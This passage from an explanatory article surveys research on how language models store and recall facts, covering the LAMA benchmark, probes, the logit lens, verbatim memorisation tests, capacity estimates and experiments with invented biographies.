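# How language models store and use facts: memorised sentences, distributed patterns, relational templates and entity priors

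## What it means for a language model to store a fact

A language model is a program that takes a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every word, or piece of a word, that could come next. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude run on large language models. After training on huge collections of text, such a model can complete "The Colosseum is in the city of" with "Rome" without looking anything up, so the information must be stored in its weights, the millions or billions of numbers set during training. Researchers disagree about how it is stored. The weights may encode particular sentences, links between things and their properties, general habits of phrasing, or expectations about what kind of thing a name refers to, and any of these can produce the right answer.

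### Fact triples and the fill-in-the-blank test

Researchers usually write a fact as a *fact triple* of subject, relation and object, such as (Astrid Lindgren, country of birth, Sweden). Wikidata, the database that accompanies Wikipedia, stores its facts in much this form. To ask a language model about a triple, researchers need a *template*, a sentence pattern that expresses the relation and has slots for the subject and object, such as "[X] was born in [Y]". They fill in the subject, leave the object blank and look at what the model puts there.

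Petroni, Rocktäschel and colleagues (2019) turned this into a benchmark called LAMA (Language Model Analysis) in *Language Models as Knowledge Bases?*. They did so partly for a practical reason. Building a database of facts from text took separate programs to find names, work out what each name referred to and classify the relations, and errors in one step spread to the next. If a model trained on raw text already held the triples, people could query the model instead. They said that a model "knows" a fact if it can predict the missing object in a sentence expressing that fact. This defines knowledge by behaviour and leaves open how the model arrives at the word.

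The largest part of LAMA has 34,039 Wikidata triples from the T-REx collection, covering 41 relations with one handwritten template each. A smaller part, Google-RE, covers places and dates of birth and places of death. Every object had to be a single token (a word or word-piece the model treats as one unit), and the models ranked a shared list of about 21,000 candidates. The best performer was BERT-large, a Google model from 2018 with 340 million weights, which fills in a masked word using the text on both sides of it. Petroni and colleagues compared it with a program that extracts relations from text, which they gave sentences known to state the facts and generous help in matching names. They also computed a baseline that gives the same ranked answers for every subject of a relation, with the most common object first. The scores below are the average percentage of facts for which the right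 object came first.

| Facts | Same answer for every subject | Relation extractor with help | BERT-large |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google-RE, all | 4.4 | 7.6 | 10.5 |
| T-REx, one-to-one relations | 1.8 | 10.0 | 74.5 |
| T-REx, many-to-one relations | 23.9 | 33.8 | 34.2 |
| T-REx, many-to-many relations | 22.0 | 36.7 | 24.3 |
| T-REx, all | 22.0 | 33.8 | 32.3 |

BERT-large roughly matched a purpose-built system, and that result started a line of research. *Give Me the Facts!* (Youssef, Koraş and colleagues, 2023) counts 44 datasets proposed or used to test models' factual knowledge.

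The same numbers give grounds for doubt, though. A baseline that ignores the subject entirely gets about two thirds of BERT-large's score on T-REx, and on many-to-many relations BERT-large beats it by barely two points. The impressive 74.5% comes from just two relations, with 937 facts between them. Petroni and colleagues themselves cautioned that BERT might have learned which words turn up together without "understanding" the sentences. One of their examples shows the problem nicely. For the birthplace of the composer Francesco Bartolomeo Conti, BERT-large gave Rome and Florence practically the same probability, followed by Naples, Milan and Bologna. Florence is correct, but this looks less like a record of Conti than a list of Italian cities. (Later researchers filtered out of LAMA the facts that a name gives away.)

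The wording of a prompt can also affect whether a model produces a fact. Petroni and colleagues argued that a single template gives only a lower bound on what a model knows, since another phrasing may draw out more. When they tried ten different Wikipedia sentences per fact, BERT's ranking of the correct object stayed fairly steady. But BERT had trained on Wikipedia, so it had probably seen many of those sentences. The steady ranking could therefore come from storing the fact itself or from memorising the individual sentences.

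### From a prompt to the next word

Most later work concerns models that, unlike BERT, process text from left to right and generate it by predicting one token at a time. Nearly all of these models are transformers, a design from 2017, and accounts of how they store facts differ on what each part of the transformer does.

The model first splits the prompt into tokens. Common words are often one token and rarer ones several. *PatchLens* (Lincroft, Chan and colleagues, 2026) notes that Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, a model from Meta, uses four tokens for "Colosseum". After splitting the prompt, a language model replaces each token with a vector, a list of numbers, from a learned table. In the largest version of GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019, the table has 50,257 tokens and each vector has 1,600 numbers. A stack of layers (48 in this version of GPT-2) then revises these vectors one layer at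 a time. The vector for one token at one layer is a *hidden state*.

Each layer does two things. *Attention* moves information between positions: for every token it computes how relevant each earlier token is, and adds in a weighted mixture of what those tokens' vectors supply. The *MLP layer* (for multi-layer perceptron) then transforms each token's vector separately from the others. It multiplies the vector by a matrix that spreads it over a larger number of dimensions, applies a simple nonlinear function such as setting negative numbers to zero, and multiplies by another matrix to bring it back to its original size. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on models' internal workings, write a layer like this, with h for the hidden states and ℓ for the number of the layer:

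h′(ℓ) = h(ℓ−1) + Attention(h(ℓ−1))

h(ℓ) = h′(ℓ) + MLP(h′(ℓ))

After the last layer, the model multiplies the final hidden state by a matrix called the *unembedding* to get a score for each token in the vocabulary. The softmax function turns these scores into probabilities that sum to one. To write a longer text, the program picks a token, appends it to the prompt and runs the model again.

This design processes text from left to right. In "Astrid Lindgren was born in", the hidden states at "Lindgren" can draw on "Astrid" but not on any later word, so they are the same whether the rest of the sentence is about her birthplace or her books. If the model retrieves facts about her at that point, it does so before processing the words that show which fact is needed. The model forms its prediction at the final "in", so attention has to carry information about Lindgren to that position.

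Every layer also *adds* its output to the hidden state it receives. The final hidden state is therefore the original token vector plus everything the attention and MLP layers added. If we ignore a rescaling step, the score for "Sweden" is also a sum, with one contribution from each component.

Training sets the values in all the matrices. The procedure repeatedly takes real text, checks what probability the model gave to the token that came next, and adjusts the weights slightly to raise that probability. No one enters facts as triples. Training on a sentence about Lindgren's birth changes weights that are also used for many other sentences, and any change that improves prediction will do. The change might be specific to Lindgren, or it might strengthen a general tendency to put places after "born in", or Nordic places after Nordic names.

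### Four ways to reach "Sweden"

*Fact Recall, Heuristics or Pure Guesswork?* (Saynova, Hagström and colleagues, 2024) uses Astrid Lindgren's birthplace to show that a correct answer reveals little about how a model produced it. A model that completes "Astrid Lindgren was born in" with "Sweden" may have stored the fact, or it may be inferring the country from her Swedish-sounding name. Other accounts in the literature bring the number of possible explanations to at least four.

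A model that completes "Astrid Lindgren was born in" may be reciting a sentence that appeared often in its training text, much as a person can finish a familiar proverb after hearing the first half. It may not be able to answer a differently worded question about her.

The model may instead hold an association in its weights between Lindgren and Sweden that does not depend on one particular sentence. This is what people usually mean when they say that a model has stored a fact.

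The answer may instead come largely from a pattern for the relation. The model has learned that "[X] was born in" calls for a place, and perhaps also a general way of getting from a person to a place that applies to anyone. If it has learned nothing about the person, it can fall back on places that often follow the phrase. Saynova and colleagues give the example "Adam Doe was born in", which a model might complete with "London" regardless of who Adam Doe is.

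Finally, the model may guess the answer from the name. In their example, a model says that Kye Ji-Su is a citizen of South Korea because the name looks Korean. The model needs no information about the individual to make this guess, and could make the same guess about a person who does not exist.

A single model can produce answers in several of these ways. Saynova and colleagues searched the outputs of GPT-2 XL and two sizes of Llama 2 for clear examples of each. In all three models, they found correct answers about well-known subjects that stayed the same when the prompt was reworded and had no obvious clue in the name or phrasing. They also found consistent, confident answers about invented people, which cannot be recall, and answers that changed with the wording, which they classed as guesswork. They then checked 1,209 prompts that earlier researchers had used to study how GPT-2 XL recalls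 facts, on the assumption that a correct answer meant recall. For 510 of these prompts, the model had likely relied on surface cues. Saynova and colleagues acknowledge that their filters detect only possible shortcuts, so these are not 510 proven guesses, but the number is large enough to make correctness a poor definition of recall.

The routes can also combine within one answer, because their contributions to a word's score add up. For example, one component may respond to Scandinavian names and raise the score for "Sweden", while another responds to Lindgren in particular and raises it further. The output depends only on the total, so there may be no clear answer to which component produced the word, although one can still ask how much each contributed.

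### Form, place and use

Arguments about stored facts often mix up three questions: what form the information takes, where in the model it is stored, and whether the model used it to produce a given answer. The form might be a memorised string or a link between two vectors. The location is described by layers, weights and token positions. Use has to be checked separately for each answer, because a model could have stored an association between Lindgren and Sweden and still answer "Sweden" mostly because her name looks Swedish.

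Answering one of these questions seldom answers the others. Barez and colleagues warn that finding the components with the strongest effect on a behaviour does not reveal how they represent the information, and that a transformer may store the same information redundantly in several places. *Representation in large language models* (2025), a philosophy paper, similarly separates the requirement that an internal state carry information about something from the requirement that the system be able to use that information. Researchers have three main tools for studying these questions, each better suited to some than to others.

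A *linear probe* is a simple classifier trained to read a property from hidden states. To test for birth countries, a researcher would run the model on thousands of names, record the hidden state at the end of each name, train the probe to predict the country and then try it on names it has not seen. *Geometric Factual Recall in Transformers* (2026) describes a similar probe that uses only the subject's hidden state, with results that peak about three quarters of the way up the layers in all three models tested. A successful probe shows that a linear map can read the information from the hidden state, but not that the model uses it. The probe may also be detecting something correlated with the property, such as the spelling of names in the case of birth countries. Belinkov (2021), in *Probing Classifiers*, describes a partial safeguard due to Hewitt and Liang, which is to train the same probe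 on randomly assigned labels and trust it only to the extent that it does better on the real ones.

That check guards against a probe that memorises its training examples, but a probe can still read information that the model makes little use of. *Decodability is Not Causality* (Tiwari, Davis and Sinha, 2026) examined a probe that reads truthfulness from the hidden states of Google's Gemma-2-9B-Instruct. Removing features that mattered to both the probe and the model flipped the model's output in up to 27% of cases. Removing the same number of features that mattered only to the probe flipped it in 6%, compared with 1% for random features.

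The *logit lens*, which needs no training, applies a model's final readout to the hidden states of earlier layers. The blogger nostalgebraist introduced it in *interpreting GPT* (2020), using GPT-2. Very early layers often gave nonsense, later ones gave words of roughly the right kind, and good guesses tended to appear well before the final layer. After "We train GPT-3, an aut", the lens gave "oreceptor" at earlier layers and "oregressive" at later ones. The lens is convenient for studying facts because it displays candidate answers as words. In an example from Lincroft and colleagues, the top reading at layer 20 for the hidden state at "Tower" in a prompt about the Eiffel Tower is "France", and the third is "Paris".

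But the logit lens assumes that middle layers encode words in the same way as the last layer, which is not always true. Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens*, found that in two other models, BLOOM and OPT 125M, the top-ranked token in more than half the layers was often the input token. Their *tuned lens* fits a correction for each layer, trained to reproduce the model's final prediction. A newer variant, the *Jacobian lens*, which Anthropic presented in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026), estimates which words a hidden state tends to make the model output, now or later, averaged over a thousand prompts. It gives readable results in earlier layers than the logit lens does, though its readings from roughly the first third of the layers are still noise. Finding out whether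 the model's answer depended on a word in any of these readouts requires a further experiment.

In a *causal intervention*, researchers change an internal state or weight and measure how the output changes. One common version is activation patching. A researcher runs the model on "The Eiffel Tower is in" and saves one hidden state, then runs the model on "The Colosseum is in" with the saved state in place of the original. If the answer switches from "Rome" to "Paris", the saved state carried enough of the difference between the two prompts to change the answer. Causal tracing, a related method, later provided much of the evidence for the claim that MLP layers store facts.

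Interventions test directly whether a model uses a state, but they have limits too. Removing a state may change nothing because the model has a second route to the answer, so this result doesn't show that the state was unused. Patching in a saved state can produce "Paris" whether the state already contains "Paris" or contains only the identity of the Eiffel Tower, from which later layers look up the city.

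## Memorised sentences: how much text models recite, and whether facts are recalled the same way

The simplest explanation of a correct answer is that the model is finishing a sentence from its training text. The weak form of this explanation, that models can supply some facts because they memorised sentences containing them, is hard to deny, since models can recite famous quotations and the opening of the US Constitution. The strong form extends this to facts in general. It could more easily be wrong, because it implies that the weights have room for at least one sentence per fact, and that a model that has memorised a text should be able to supply the facts in it.

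### Testing for recitation

*Verbatim memorisation* is the ability to reproduce a stretch of training text word for word when given the text before it. The usual test follows *Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models* (Carlini, Lee and colleagues, 2022). The researchers split a training passage into a prefix of *k* tokens and a suffix, gave the model the prefix and took its most probable token at every step. If the output matched the suffix exactly, they called the suffix extractable with *k* tokens of context. For example, if the training text contains "My phone number is 555-6789", a model passes if it continues "My phone number is" with those digits. In the experiments, the suffix was 50 tokens long, or about 25 words.

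A match alone does not prove memorisation, because any decent model can continue a number sequence or a stock phrase. Carlini and colleagues therefore gave the same prompts, drawn from an 825-gigabyte text collection called the Pile, to GPT-2, which had trained on different web text. The sample deliberately over-represented repeated text. GPT-2 completed about 6% of the passages, while a similarly sized GPT-Neo model trained on the Pile completed 40%. *Detecting Functional Memorization in Code Language Models* (2026) applies the same logic to code, counting a function as memorised only if the model trained on it reproduces it almost exactly and a reference model does not. The reference model also reproduced many functions, so a raw count of matches would have overstated memorisation.

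Exact matching can also miss memorised passages. Eichin, Mondorf and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Forget! Decomposing the Training Dynamics of Memorization in Language Models*, repeated the test on passages that earlier researchers had listed as memorised by Pythia, a family of open models with public training data. One wrong token out of 32 was enough for a passage to fail, and some 10–20% did, probably because small numerical differences between computers changed a few tokens.

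### Memorising a text without learning its facts

*FictionalQA* (Kirchenbauer, Mongkolsupawan and colleagues, 2025) separates verbatim memorisation from two looser kinds. A model shows *factual memorisation* when it can give the content of a text in quite different words, and *stylistic memorisation* when it reproduces the text's format and recurring phrases but not its content.

To study these kinds separately, they needed facts that no model could have been trained on. They had OpenAI's GPT-4o invent 100 events, write a structured fact sheet for each, and turn each sheet into 15 documents, including news articles, blog posts and corporate manuals. GPT-4o also wrote five questions per document, 7,500 in all. They removed duplicates and questions that GPT-4o could answer without the document, which left 3,036. They then trained several Llama and Gemma models further on 5% invented documents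 and 95% ordinary web text, and tested them with four-option multiple-choice questions.

The models learned least from the fact sheets, which are plain lists of people, places, dates and events. Their prediction error on the sheets fell almost to zero, which means they had memorised most of the text, yet they gained less on the questions than models trained on the varied documents. The comparison is imperfect because the training set had only about 66 sheets, so the models saw each one far more often than they saw any document, and the questions may cover details that appear only in the documents. Even so, the models memorised a text full of facts almost perfectly and gained little ability to answer questions about them, which is some evidence against the strong account.

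Another of their experiments shows why tests of factual memorisation should include facts the model wasn't trained on. They trained Llama-3.1-8B on documents about two thirds of the events and held back the rest. Accuracy rose from 31.9% to 45.3% on questions about the trained events, and from 30.5% to 43.4% on questions about the held-out events. The gains are 13.4 and 12.9 points, so nearly all the improvement came from something other than the particular facts, such as learning what sort of answer these documents tend to contain. Kirchenbauer and colleagues note that some questions had wrong options that were easy to rule out, and they suspect that documents about different events overlap more than they intended.

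### What makes a model recite

Carlini and colleagues found that recitation rises steadily with the logarithm of the model's size, of the number of times the passage occurs in the training text, and of the prefix's length. Within the GPT-Neo family, a tenfold increase in size raised the share of passages recited by 19 percentage points. The largest model, with 6 billion weights, completed 33% of passages after a 50-token prefix and 65% after a 450-token one. These figures come from the sample weighted towards repeated text. For the Pile as a whole, they estimated that the largest model could recite at least 1% of the text that GPT-2 XL could not.

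A model can have a passage stored in its weights and yet recite it only after hundreds of tokens of exact context, which a person asking a short question does not provide. The strong account, that models recall facts by reciting memorised sentences, would have to explain how "Where was Astrid Lindgren born?" triggers a recitation that normally needs a long prefix.

Recent models also recite small fractions of their training text, and repetition is still the biggest factor. *LLMs Can Leak Training Data But Do They Want To?* (2026) reports tests in which open models had to produce the next 50 tokens of a training document. OLMo 3, from the Allen Institute for AI, did so in 1.28% of attempts, and Comma, a model trained on openly licensed text, in 2.15%. Comma's rate was 0.9% for passages that occurred once in its training data and 48.5% for those that occurred ten times or more. Only 26 of about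 1,000 prompts came from passages that occurred ten times or more, but by these figures they accounted for more than half of Comma's recitations.

Tests on whole documents give similar results. *Fine PT-PT Web* (2026), which presents a collection of Portuguese web text, reports a test in which a model was given the first half of a training document. In over 99% of cases, the continuation matched the original for no more than six words in a row. *TildeOpen LLM* (2026) reports a similar result for 965 documents in many languages. One of the exceptions was an Estonian medical text that occurred three times in the Estonian training data and twice more alongside translations.

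Models memorise some rare passages, so it is not obvious why others need repetition. Eichin and colleagues looked for an explanation in the training of Pythia. Every training step shifts the weights slightly, and they calculated whether shifts caused by other text helped or hurt the prediction of a given passage. For memorised passages that occurred more than five times, the other text mostly hurt, from about step 256 until the end of training. Repetition seems to counteract this. For memorised passages that occurred five times or fewer, the effect of other text averaged out near zero, so the effect of a few exposures could last. The samples were small (32 passages of each kind), and the researchers simulated the updates at saved checkpoints instead of recording the real ones. Still, the result means that a fact's rarity does not rule out a memorised sentence as its source.

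### How much text fits in the weights

Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, measured capacity by training small GPT-style models on random strings. Random strings have no patterns to learn, so a model can predict one better than chance only by storing information about it. Each string had 64 tokens, drawn from a vocabulary of 2,048, and therefore contained 64 × log₂ 2,048 = 704 bits. After training, they worked out how many bits it would take to write down all the strings with the model's predictions as an aid. For *N* strings, the amount stored is the saving:

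bits stored = 704 × N − (sum over all strings of −log₂ of the probability the model gives the string)

As they added strings, this total rose and then levelled off at about 3.6 bits per weight. Doubling the numerical precision of the weights raised the average only from 3.51 to 3.83 bits per weight.

Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, measured how much factual knowledge models store. They trained models on invented biographies with randomly chosen details and calculated the minimum number of bits a model must hold to predict them as well as it did. Models stored about 2 bits per weight when each fact occurred 1,000 times in training and about 1 bit when it occurred 100 times. When useless text made up seven eighths of the training tokens, the capacity for facts seen 100 times fell by a factor of 20. Allen-Zhu and Li say this knowledge is not word-by-word memorisation,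 since the models could also use it to answer questions.

Morris and colleagues give the example of a model with 8 billion weights trained on 15 trillion tokens. At 3.6 bits per weight, it can hold about 29 billion bits, or 3.6 gigabytes, which is one bit for every 520 tokens of training text. They put the size of that text at about 7 terabytes, nearly 2,000 times the model's capacity. Their figure looks low, since it works out at less than half a byte per token, but a higher one would only widen the gap. Much of any text is predictable, so it can be compressed, but even at a hundredth of its size this text would be about 20 times the model's capacity.

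The model therefore cannot be storing all its training sentences, but it could be storing the frequent ones. If a compressed sentence takes 100 bits, the same weights have room for nearly 290 million sentences and nothing else. An individual fact takes much less space. In Allen-Zhu and Li's biographies, a birthplace is one of 200 cities, which takes log₂ 200, or about 7.6 bits. Training favours whatever improves prediction, and when space is short, storing the city once improves it more than storing every sentence that mentions the city. But even the facts may not all fit. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) cites an estimate that memorising everything in Wikidata would take about a trillion weights and 100 passes through the data.

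Morris and colleagues also trained models on real web text from which they had removed every duplicate. With a very small training set, the models could recite all of it from 32-token prefixes. As the training set grew, the recitation rate fell until it was almost exactly the rate for text the models had never seen. The passages they still completed correctly were ones a model could predict without having memorised them. This suggests that models trained on a large set can't recite an average sentence they have seen only once. The experiment doesn't describe commercial models, because real training collections contain repeats that filters miss.

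### Idioms and facts

None of this settles whether a model recalls facts the same way it completes memorised phrases. To study the question, Haviv, Cohen and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding Transformer Memorization Recall Through Idioms*, collected phrases that a model could hardly complete except from memory. Each prompt had to have only one correct continuation, which no part of the prompt gave away. Many idioms meet these criteria. Someone who knows English but not the idiom about crying over spilt milk might guess that the last word is "wine", "water" or "juice". "It's raining cats and" does not qualify, because "cats" alone suggests "dogs". The final set contained 814 idioms, of which the medium-sized GPT-2 completed 364.

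They then read candidate words out of each layer with the same method as the logit lens. Idioms that a model completed correctly showed two phases. In the earlier layers, the right word climbed from a rank in the thousands to the top of the list while its probability stayed close to zero. In the later layers, its probability rose sharply to above 0.6. Idioms that the model got wrong, and ordinary snippets of Wikipedia, showed a more gradual pattern, with the probability ending near 0.2. To check that the early layers mattered, Haviv and colleagues switched off most of the MLP output in up to three neighbouring layers of the medium GPT-2. This always changed the answer in the first layer but rarely did in the upper layers.

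For facts, Haviv and colleagues used a version of LAMA that leaves out questions whose answers can be guessed from a name. The same GPT-2 completed 786 of 17,855 statements correctly, about 4%, and these correct completions went through the same two phases. One difference was that the probability of the chosen word dropped from 0.62 to 0.21 in the last two layers. They attribute this drop to the loose wording of the statements. In 82 of 100 cases they checked, the model's top five words included more than one acceptable continuation.

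The resemblance exists, but it is weak evidence that models recall facts the way they recall memorised sentences. The readout shows when a word becomes the model's top prediction but not where the information came from, so an association between two names could produce the same curve as a stored sentence. The experiment also compares correct, confident completions with mistakes, so part of the difference may reflect confidence. The switching-off experiment covered only idioms. Haviv and colleagues consider facts a poor test of memorisation, since prompts about facts often contain clues and the same fact can appear in many wordings.

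### Removing recitation from a model

A more direct test is to damage a model's ability to recite and see what else gets worse. Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues did this with OLMo-2 7B, an open model with 7 billion weights, in *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature* (2025).

Their method uses the *curvature* of the loss, the model's prediction error. Curvature is high in a given direction if the error rises steeply when the weights shift that way. A single memorised passage has very high curvature in some directions, because a small change to the weights is enough to spoil the recitation. These directions differ between passages, so they are nearly flat when averaged over a large body of text, while directions that many texts depend on stay curved. Ranking directions by average curvature therefore sorts them roughly by how widely the model uses them, without anyone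 having to label passages as memorised.

To get the ranking, they ran the model on about 20 million tokens. For each weight matrix W they studied in the MLP layers, they recorded the vectors *a* going in and the error gradients *g* coming back at the output, and averaged the products of each with itself to get two matrices, A = E[aaᵀ] and G = E[ggᵀ]. The eigenvectors of A, written vⱼ, are the main directions in which the inputs vary, and the eigenvalues μⱼ measure how much. The eigenvectors uᵢ and eigenvalues λᵢ of G do the same for the gradients. One can then write W as a sum of simple pieces, one for each pair of directions:

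W = Σ Cᵢⱼ uᵢvⱼᵀ, where Cᵢⱼ = uᵢᵀWvⱼ

The estimated curvature of a piece is λᵢμⱼ. Merullo and colleagues kept the pieces with the highest curvature, enough to make up 60% of the total, and set the rest to zero. They did this to two of the three MLP matrices in layers 23, 24 and 25 of the model's 32, which they had chosen by trying different combinations.

The recitation test used passages that the model could continue for 48 tokens after a 64-token prefix, and historical quotations for which it could supply the last eight tokens. The scores are percentages.

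| Task | Before the edit | After the edit | Share kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reciting training passages | 99.9 | 3.4 | 3 |
| Reciting historical quotations | 99.9 | 16.1 | 16 |
| Arithmetic word problems (GSM8K) | 67.5 | 44.7 | 66 |
| Facts from memory (PopQA) | 80.7 | 59.8 | 74 |
| Facts from memory (TriviaQA) | 78.0 | 64.8 | 83 |
| Facts from memory (Relations) | 74.9 | 64.4 | 86 |
| TriviaQA with the relevant Wikipedia page | 76.0 | 72.0 | 95 |
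| Evaluating Boolean expressions | 76.4 | 81.2 | 106 |

Facts lie between recitation and logic. The model lost some of its ability to answer from memory but almost none of its ability to answer from a page in front of it, so the damage is mainly to retrieval from the weights. (The edit also made the model somewhat worse at predicting ordinary text.)

Most facts survived the edit and almost no recitations did, but this doesn't show that facts are independent of memorised sentences, because the two scores are not comparable. A recitation fails if any one of its 48 tokens is wrong, while an answer to a factual question may need only one or two correct tokens. If each token independently had a 93% chance of surviving the edit, only about 3% of the 48-token passages would survive. Working backwards in the same way from the share of eight-token quotations that survived gives about 80% per token,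 which is in the range of the shares kept for facts. Real errors are not independent, but the gap between 3% and 80% is no evidence against the strong account.

The shared damage does not support it either. The edit removes weights that few texts use, whatever those weights hold. Arithmetic, for example, suffered more than facts did. In one word problem about sheep, the edited model wrote out the same steps as the original and correctly reached 20, 80 and 160, but then added them up to 220 instead of 260. The correct sum is unlikely to come from a stored sentence. Precise calculation probably depends on weights with a narrow purpose, although Merullo and colleagues acknowledge that the model may have memorised some arithmetic and that they can only speculate about why arithmetic is so fragile.

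Facts would be fragile for the same reason. The link between one company and its chief executive helps predict very little of the training text, so the weights that carry it will rank low whether they encode a sentence or an association between two names. The drops in accuracy across relations fit this explanation. Accuracy fell by 78% on companies' chief executives but hardly changed on countries' largest cities, which come up often. The frequency ordering is approximate because Merullo and colleagues took it from an earlier OLMo model trained on different data.

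## From a recited sentence to a usable fact

A model could complete "Abraham Lincoln was born in" with "Hodgenville" and still fail when asked which city Lincoln was born in. An *encoded fact* is one that a model can reproduce in at least one context, usually one close to its training text. A *recallable fact* is an encoded fact that the model can also give when asked in other wordings. A model that has only memorised a sentence stating Lincoln's birthplace has still encoded that fact, so a fact can count as encoded however the model stores it. Experiments on recall reveal more about how a fact is stored because they show which prompts elicit it.

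### One biography or five

Allen-Zhu and Li produced this gap under controlled conditions in *Knowledge Storage and Extraction* (2023), an earlier paper in the same series as their work on capacity. When a model trained on web text answers correctly, it may have learned the answer from a biography or from a copy of the question in its training data. To rule out copies, they invented 100,000 people and gave each a random birth date, birth city, university, field of study and employer. The employer determined a sixth attribute, the city where the person worked. In the basic version, each person had one six-sentence biography, and the attributes always appeared in the same order. For example, Anya Briar Forger's biography gives her birth date, then says that she lived in Princeton as a child, attended MIT, studied communications and worked at Meta, in Menlo Park.

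They trained a small GPT-2-style model on these biographies alone, going through the whole set 540 times. They then trained it on questions and answers about half of the people, such as "Which company did Anya Briar Forger work for?", and tested it on questions about the other half. The question training teaches the model how to respond to questions. To pass the test, it must do so for people who appeared only in the biographies.

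The model predicted the first token of an attribute with over 99% accuracy when given the biography up to that point, but its accuracy on the test questions averaged 9.7%. More than half of that came from the birth date, which the model got right 33% of the time and which directly followed the name in every biography. Some of the rest requires no knowledge of the person, since answering "New York" to every question about a work city scores 13.7%. A model more than five times larger, trained for 1,350 passes, also failed. Methods that change very few weights helped only slightly, so forgetting during the question training is not the main cause of the failure.

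Allen-Zhu and Li then kept the model and the training settings the same and varied the biographies.

| Biographies for each person | Average accuracy on test questions (%) |
|---|---|
| One, same order for everyone | 9.7 |
| One, sentences shuffled | 4.4 |
| Five, reworded, same order | 41 |
| Five, same wording, shuffled | 70 |
| Five, reworded and shuffled | 96.6 |

To find out why, they trained probes, linear apart from a small adjustment to the token vectors, on the model's final hidden states at six points in each biography, just before each attribute appears. At the first point, the text contains a name and no attributes, so if a probe can predict the employer there, the model must have retrieved it from the name. With one fixed biography, the probe's accuracy for the employer stayed around 2%, barely above guessing, until just before the employer appeared, when it jumped to nearly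 100%. With five reworded and shuffled biographies, accuracy was nearly 100% for all six attributes at the first point.

In the fixed-order biographies, the model always predicts the employer after a name, a birth date, a city, a university and a field of study. It can learn to use that whole passage as the cue, in which case the name alone is not enough for it to recall the employer when asked. When the order varies, only the name always comes before the employer, so linking the two is the reliable way to predict the employer.

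Another probe took only the person's name as input, and its accuracy rose and fell with question accuracy across the different versions of the training data. This is only a correlation, but it makes it much more likely that question answering depends on the link to the name.

Varied biographies of some people can help a model answer questions about others. Allen-Zhu and Li added another 100,000 people with five varied biographies each, and trained the model on questions about these people only. Accuracy on the original people, who still had one biography each, rose from 4.4% to 86.8%. With more natural biographies written by a Llama model, it rose from 10.0% to 76.3%. Ordinary text from Wikipedia and books did not have this effect, so the added text has to resemble the original biographies. The model seems to learn a general way of attaching attributes to names, which it then applies to people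 described in only one wording. This may be why models trained on the web can answer questions about people whose biography appeared only once or twice.

Mixing the questions about half of the people into the original training also worked. Accuracy on questions about the other half reached 86.6%, even with only one biography per person. The model learned to answer the questions before it learned the biographies, so it apparently had links from names to attributes before it memorised the passages.

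### Facts learned by rote

Wu, Das and colleagues (2026) found in *Rote Learning Considered Useful* that a fact can become usable without varied text or early practice with questions. They taught Qwen2.5-1.5B, which was already pretrained on ordinary text, 100 invented facts for each of five relations, with a meaningless token in place of the relation. For "mother", one training line was "Gene Finley [X] Cody Ross". After 20 passes, they trained the model for one pass on half of the facts with a single ordinary prompt, such as "Who is Gene Finley's mother?"

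Accuracy with new wordings rose from 36% to 76%. For the relation "author", training on one fact with one prompt, repeated eight times, brought accuracy on the remaining facts to about 75%. More rote learning made the facts more usable. With 50 facts in the second stage, accuracy was 35% when the model had memorised the pairs for three passes and 98% when it had done so for ten. After training with English prompts, the model could also give the answers in German, Spanish, Chinese and Japanese.

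Differences in scoring explain part of the contrast with the biographies, but probably not all of it. Wu and colleagues counted an answer as correct if the right name appeared anywhere in the next 50 tokens, while Allen-Zhu and Li required an exact match. On new wordings, the average probability of the right name reached only 0.17.

A better explanation is that "rote" covers two different cases here. In "Gene Finley [X] Cody Ross", only one token separates the names, so the model has to predict the second from the first. This attaches the fact to the person from the start, and later training only has to teach the model that a question about someone's mother calls for the same link as [X]. In a fixed biography, the model can attach the employer to all the text before it, and question training then fails to move the link to the name. The 33% score for birth dates, the only attribute that directly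 followed the name, fits this account.

Pretraining probably helps too. Qwen2.5 had already processed a great deal of text about mothers and authors, while the biography models had no other text to learn from. But it can't be the whole explanation, because Allen-Zhu and Li report that a later study confirmed their findings on a pretrained 7-billion-weight Llama model. A direct test would train Wu and colleagues' models on one long, fixed biography per person, which neither paper does.

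In a 2025 version of their paper, Wu and colleagues also had the model memorise the facts with an ordinary prompt instead of the meaningless token. The model could still learn to answer a second prompt, but learning it badly damaged its answers to the first. Memorised facts seem to be more stable when they are tied to a token with no other use.

### Answering a question and reasoning with the answer

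A model that can give a fact in answer to a reworded question may still be poor at using it elsewhere. Zhang, Li and Wu (2024), in *Co-occurrence is not Factual Association in Language Models*, invented 20 pairs of facts, such as that Copperton is the capital of Andoria and that Copperton is famous for its lions. One training text stated each fact directly in ten wordings, while the other only implied the facts. With real names, the second text would say that London is coloured red, Paris green and Rome blue, and then that the capital of France is coloured green. France appears equally often with all three cities, so the model can't predict "green" by counting which words occur together and has to work out which city is the capital.

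Llama 3 8B answered simple questions perfectly after training on either text. After the direct statements, it scored only 58.2% on four-option multiple-choice questions and 38.8% on questions that combine two facts, such as which animal the capital of Andoria is famous for. After the indirect text, it scored 98.8% and 92.5%. The models trained on direct statements also gave the capital about the same probability after "is" as after "is not". Zhang and colleagues conclude that these models had mostly learned which words appear together.

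They then undid the training layer by layer, resetting weights to their earlier values. After the model had trained on direct statements, its answers to simple questions depended mainly on changes in the middle layers. Its simple answers after indirect text, and its multiple-choice answers after either kind of text, depended on changes in the lowest third of the layers. Because this experiment changed the model instead of only probing it, it is fairly good evidence that one fact can leave two traces in a model, in different places and with different uses.

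It is less certain whether one trace is a "true" association and the other mere co-occurrence, because a model could hold the association and ignore the word "not". The indirect passages also list several cities, only one of which is right, so they resemble multiple-choice questions and may have trained the model for that test. That training would not easily explain the success on questions that combine two facts. The result still limits what the biography experiments establish, because ten wordings of a fact were enough for answering questions about it but not for reasoning with it.

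### One-way links

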